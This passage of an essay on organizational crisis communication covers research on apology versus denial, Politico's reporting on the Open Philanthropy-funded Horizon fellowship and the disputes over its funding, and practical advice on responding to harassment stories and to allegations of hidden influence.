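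Public doubt can discourage people from speaking. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, the woman whose Forum post drew the "bigoted" comment, took the post down after the replies left her feeling exposed. Severe reactions can discourage people too. A woman commenting on the board's statement about Cotton-Barratt wrote that she would now never report anything to Community Health, and that disproportionate reactions discourage openness. These are individual accounts, so we can't know from them how many others feel the same. They suggest that a woman should know, before she reports anything, how much control she'll have over what happens next.

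### Apology and denial in experiments

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested whether an apology or a denial restores more trust. They showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant whose references had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She either took responsibility and apologized, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

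| Ruling | Accusation | Her integrity, after apology / denial | Willingness to hire her, after apology / denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Didn't know the rules | 5.32 / 4.27 | 4.56 / 4.22 |
| None | Did it on purpose | 2.73 / 4.39 | 3.57 / 4.45 |
| Guilty | Didn't know the rules | 4.60 / 2.62 | 4.21 / 2.85 |
| Guilty | Did it on purpose | 2.63 / 2.72 | 4.07 / 2.82 |
| Innocent | Didn't know the rules | 5.34 / 5.07 | 5.20 / 5.31 |
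| Innocent | Did it on purpose | 3.39 / 5.30 | 4.38 / 5.67 |

When nobody knew the truth, she regained more trust by apologizing if the accusation was ignorance and by denying it if the accusation was dishonesty. The researchers' explanation is that people expect a competent person to fail occasionally, so admitting one failure does little harm. But they think only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so they condemn her after a single admission. Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot study, the accusation of deliberate misreporting cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. A denial recovered about three-quarters of that drop, and an apology about a fifth.

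After a guilty ruling, however, the accountant who had denied deliberate misreporting was rated no more honest than the one who had apologized, and students were much less willing to hire her. But on most measures, having lied barely lowered her ratings further, and Kim and colleagues warn that this could tempt guilty people to deny wrongdoing.

Later research on organizations is mixed. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis studied a company accused of corruption and reported their result in the title, *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an organization's apology raised trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but that it also had an effect that lowered trust. So an organization can't count on honesty to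 help its reputation.

An organization still shouldn't deny a true charge. A false denial implies that the women who came forward lied, and it leaves other people exposed to the same man. None of this research measured either harm. Kim and colleagues asked students to judge a stranger in a video, and didn't ask anyone whether they would report an assault to their employer. Lies about misconduct are also hard to sustain when several people know the truth.

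The organization and the accused person usually face different charges. An accusation of harassment concerns the man's integrity, while an organization that mishandled a complaint has often failed mainly in competence. For failures of competence, an apology worked better in these experiments too. CEA could apologize for having had no conflict-of-interest policy without deciding whether every allegation in the press was true.

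### What to do when such a story appears

1. Protect the people affected. Contact those you can identify, privately, and ask what they want before acting. Offer them someone to talk to who doesn't work for you, and never discourage them from going to the police. If a child may be at risk, find out at once whether the law requires you to report it. Keep the accused person away from events and from anyone he has power over while you investigate, and make clear to him and to others that this isn't a verdict.

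2. Give the investigation to outsiders. Nobody who is a friend of the accused or who handled the original complaint should run it, and it should cover your own organization's conduct as well as his. Tell him what the allegations are and let him answer them. Let the complainant see the evidence that concerns her. CEA decided Frances's case without showing her the document, and the appeal investigator criticized it for that.

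3. Publish a short statement on the first day. State which incidents you are looking into, who will investigate, how people can reach them, and the date of your next update. Post on that date even if you can report only that the work is unfinished. The EV investigation took about a year, and a promise of quick answers would have failed.

4. Correct errors narrowly. If the article implies that you did nothing about a man you had already banned, send the outlet proof of the ban, after checking that the details won't identify a woman who wants to stay anonymous. Don't speculate about an accuser's motives or mental health. If you haven't yet been able to check a claim, don't dispute it.

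5. Publish what you found and what you changed, with as much detail as confidentiality allows. Name the person responsible for each new rule and the date it takes effect. A year later, have an outsider check recent complaints to see whether staff followed the rules, and publish that result too.

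## When the story alleges hidden influence

### What Politico reported

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* got most of its checkable facts right, so Horizon had little to correct. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and was using it to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

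Much of this was public. Politico found the OpenAI job in the fellow's biography on Horizon's website. Open Philanthropy's own grants database includes the "nearly $3 million" it set aside in 2022, with the exact sum, $2,869,940, and the names of the 15 fellows and their hosts. But when Open Philanthropy (2022) advertised earlier for a second cohort on the EA Forum, it named ten places where the first fellows worked and left out the two in the Senate, possibly because those placements weren't settled yet.

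The story was weaker on what the fellows did. It said they appeared to have "direct roles in writing AI bills", but didn't name a bill any of them had worked on. Its evidence was a web page on which Open Philanthropy said congressional fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

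Two ethics experts objected to the arrangement but wanted different remedies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon could have met much of that demand by making sure that everyone who dealt with a fellow knew who paid the fellow's salary. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work at all on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Disclosure wouldn't meet that objection, and Horizon could hardly keep its fellows off AI issues when its purpose was to supply AI experts. It could only have satisfied Stretton by finding funders with no stake in AI policy.

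Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the official had no financial interest in the company, and Moskovitz promised that any returns would go to philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer answers the suspicion that he would profit personally, but not the objection that a charity holding Anthropic shares shouldn't help pay for AI policy staff.

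The critics' biggest fear was that worries about future catastrophes would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, pointed to bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those companies and help smaller rivals. This is a dispute about policy, and Politico didn't measure whether Congress was neglecting present harms. Horizon couldn't have asked for a correction, but it could have described its fellows' work. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, did so some weeks later, when he mentioned fellows who had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on free COVID tests.

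### Horizon's answers

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He and Levine pointed out that other organizations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), pay for technology fellows in Congress.

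The answer about offices fits the programme's own description. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page that recruited the second cohort, says that fellows draw up a shortlist of hosts, staff introduce them to hiring managers, and the host decides whether to accept a fellow.

Zwetsloot's answer about screening left out that the funder's interests had once mattered in choosing fellows. Politico had found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider people who, like Open Philanthropy, were interested in "global catastrophic risks" and in how technology will affect the distant future. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect candidates to share a worldview. The document didn't prove that anyone had screened for beliefs, since a person can be interested in catastrophic risks and think them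 unlikely.

Politico could have quoted stronger evidence. In its call for the first cohort, Open Philanthropy listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as the first quality it wanted after the right level of seniority. In its call for the second cohort, it dropped "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with its priorities. That cohort was due to start work in 2023, so some of the fellows in Congress when the story ran had probably applied under this wording.

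Zwetsloot spoke in the present tense, and Horizon may well have stopped asking for alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities by then. If so, he could have said that Open Philanthropy had looked for people who shared its priorities when it ran the programme, that Horizon had dropped this requirement, and what Horizon looked for instead. Politico would still have had a story, but it couldn't have used the document to contradict his denial.

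His answer about policy goals also missed part of the charge. A funder doesn't need to instruct fellows if it can choose people who already care about the same problems. The first call said openly that the fellowship aimed to "grow the community" working on US policy relevant to Open Philanthropy's longtermist work. Many foundations try something similar, and Horizon could have defended the practice instead of talking only about its independence.

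The comparison with other fellowships was fair, but it didn't protect anyone. Seven weeks later, the same Politico reporter published *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay the salaries of AI staff through AAAS. When an organization defends itself by saying others do the same, it shows only that the practice is common, and it may give the reporter the next story.

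### The question Horizon left open

Politico asked Zwetsloot what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. He said Horizon now operated independently, but didn't answer the question. Levine wouldn't say how much his organization had spent on the fellows since the first grant, because the number was "in flux".

Zwetsloot gave a fuller account in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, an interview The Chronicle of Philanthropy published at the end of November 2023. He said that he had known Open Philanthropy from an earlier job, that it had incubated the fellowship because he had no nonprofit of his own, and that its launch grants gave Horizon "some runway". He also said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. An editor's note listed two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado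 Foundation, but the interview still gave no percentage.

Tax filings give part of the answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the grants that donors reported making to Horizon, and the table totals them by year. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Donor-advised funds are accounts at a larger charity, whose public filings don't name the person behind each gift.

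| Year | All recorded grants | From Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy's action fund | Through donor-advised funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.55 million | $0.10 million | $6.45 million |
| 2023 | $11.98 million | $11.84 million | Under $0.01 million |
| 2024 | $11.55 million | None | $11.23 million |

Good Ventures gave about 99% of the grants recorded for 2023, while the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $10,000. Naming a small donor beside a very large one without giving the amounts makes funding look more varied than it is.

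None of these figures is the share Politico asked for. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts Horizon's total revenue for 2023 at $4.35 million, far less than the Good Ventures grant alone, perhaps because the two filings count a multi-year grant in different years. For 2024, outsiders can't tell who gave most of the money. Horizon could have settled the matter by sharing its own accounts. Because it didn't, reporters had to work from the filings, and "99%" may make Horizon look worse than the true share would.

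It isn't clear whether Horizon asked Politico for a correction. An archived copy of the story has no correction note, but organizations often request corrections privately, so this doesn't show that Horizon stayed silent. It kept talking to reporters, as the Chronicle interview shows. By June 2026, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), it was also stating that it takes no government or corporate money. That statement is useful but doesn't answer Politico's question, which was about a foundation.

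### How the story spread

Four days after Politico published, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Politico hadn't used the word "covertly", though one of its sources had called the arrangement "kind of hidden". Fortune didn't name Horizon and left out every reply from Horizon and Open Philanthropy. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing", which Politico hadn't done either.

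The story then reached the government. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to four federal agencies about outside organizations that paid for AI staff (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). His letter to the National Science Foundation cites Politico in a footnote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He argued that the fellows they funded might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

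In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reused Stretton's two-year-old quotation. Politico's critics had feared that fellows would help AI companies through licensing, but the Examiner was writing about limits on selling advanced chips to China. It noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

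The Examiner also made a small error in describing the first $2.9 million as seed funding for Horizon. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, the money went to individual fellows, some of their hosts and the costs of the programme. Horizon could have proved this with one link, but it would probably have gained nothing, because the obvious next question was how large the real launch grants had been.

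The Examiner printed Horizon's reply, including its statement that fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors". It reported nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and said some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. These details are better evidence of independence than anything Horizon told Politico. Some AI safety advocates have the opposite complaint about Horizon, that many of its fellows don't share their worries.

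### What Horizon's growth can tell us

Horizon kept growing. Its first cohort had 15 fellows. Its 2025 call for applicants mentioned a community of more than 85 colleagues and alumni, and the 2026 call, which Opportunity Desk (2026) reposted, mentioned more than 100.

Horizon's numbers don't show that it handled the story well. Congress and the agencies badly wanted people who understood AI, and would have kept wanting them whatever Horizon said to Politico. Horizon also had a large grant to spend. All 15 finalists in the first cohort found a host before the story appeared, so a perfect placement rate afterwards can't be a result of the response. We also don't know whether any office turned a fellow away because of the article, or how fast Horizon would have grown without it.

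A little evidence suggests that the Chronicle interview helped. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation by an organization that advises donors, lists the interview among its further reading and leaves out the Politico story. It also quotes Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, though a senator who wants more expertise in government can still object to who pays for it.

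### When the organization funds journalists

Some EA-aligned donors also pay for reporting on AI, which can look like a way to get fairer coverage. Later in November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported on that funding. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of reporters at outlets including NBC News, Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

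The Examiner reviewed the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It reported no comparison with other journalists who cover AI, many of whom presumably write about the same things. Its examples included deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which are close to the present harms that critics in Politico had accused the same funder of pushing aside.

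Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. NBC's disclosure was a better defence. Its Tarbell fellow had written about claims that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. NBC disclosed in the article that the institute partly funded Tarbell, so the Examiner could report the connection but couldn't say that NBC had hidden it.

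A donor that funds journalism should insist on this kind of notice in every relevant article and have no say over topics or hiring. It also has to accept that its funding makes friendly coverage less useful. If Coefficient Giving indirectly pays the salary of a TIME reporter who writes a favourable article, the organizations it funds can't fairly cite that article as independent support.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

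The attacks that began in September 2026 were different from Politico's story. The Defense Department's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", contains no factual claim that anyone could correct, and the same is largely true of the White House memo's charge, "shrimp over families". Horizon had an added difficulty because the Defense Department was one of the first places to host one of its fellows.

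CEA answered more openly than its earlier advice about the press suggested it would. Robinson's point to AFP about how much EA money had gone to global health was the most useful reply, because readers can check it against grant records. But a total over many years doesn't show where the money goes now, and critics of EA's role in AI policy care mostly about the present.

Singer's opening about the president's approval rating may encourage people who already agree with him, but it gives an official who has to work with the administration no reason to listen. Olvera's account of how much effective altruists disagree is probably the best reply for a curious reader. Anthropic's leaders had said they weren't effective altruists. An organization can say this if it is true, but it should disclose its funding and personal ties to the movement in the same statement, or a reporter will.

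Most Americans in Politico's poll were worried about AI, so an AI safety organization probably has a large audience for its views on AI and less reason to spend time defending the EA label.

A political campaign therefore needs a different response, in some ways, from a reported investigation. Politico had to seek comment and could have corrected an error. Officials who want an enemy don't have to do either, and each angry reply gives them something new to post. An organization can usually ignore a slogan and write to the people it works with. If the campaign makes a specific allegation, such as an illegal payment, the organization should check the facts and answer with documents, as it would answer a newspaper. If it receives a subpoena or a letter from a senator, it needs a lawyer.

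Organizations risk treating every hostile article as part of the campaign. The Examiner is a conservative outlet, but it asked Horizon for comment, printed the answer and later used public-records requests to get documents. Critics on the left deserve the same care. Jacobin's claim that EA increasingly funds itself calls for a percentage and an explanation of how it was calculated, which is what Politico wanted from Horizon. Williams's argument that EA is too close to the AI industry deserves a reply about those ties, rather than one that points to the administration's hostility to EA.

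### What to do about money and ties

1. Publish the facts before anyone asks. List every large donor with the amount and year, and include the original donor behind a donor-advised fund if that person agrees. If they don't, state how much of your income comes from donors you can't name. Add board seats, investments, marriages and recent jobs that connect your leaders or main funders to companies affected by your work. Keep old recruitment pages available, with a note of what changed and when.

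2. Answer the funding question with a figure. Horizon could have said, "Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided this percentage of our income last year, and we expect this percentage next year." If the number is high, admit it and explain what the funder can and can't decide. If it is still changing, give a range and a date for the final figure. An organization that won't give the number shouldn't describe its funding as diverse.

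3. Separate disclosure from conflicts. Decide which work a person shouldn't do because of a past employer or an investment, write the rule down, and name someone who can enforce it. A fellow who has just left OpenAI might stay off a bill that would license OpenAI, for example, while still advising on biosecurity. Check that the host office accepts the rule, because the office assigns the work.

4. Brief partners directly. Politico contacted at least six congressional offices and committees about their fellows, and one never answered. Each host should already have a page stating who pays the fellow, what the fellow works on, who supervises them and whom to call at the organization. Send it when the fellow starts, and call again as soon as a reporter gets in touch. Don't ask a partner to defend you in public, and don't name an office as proof of your neutrality without its permission.
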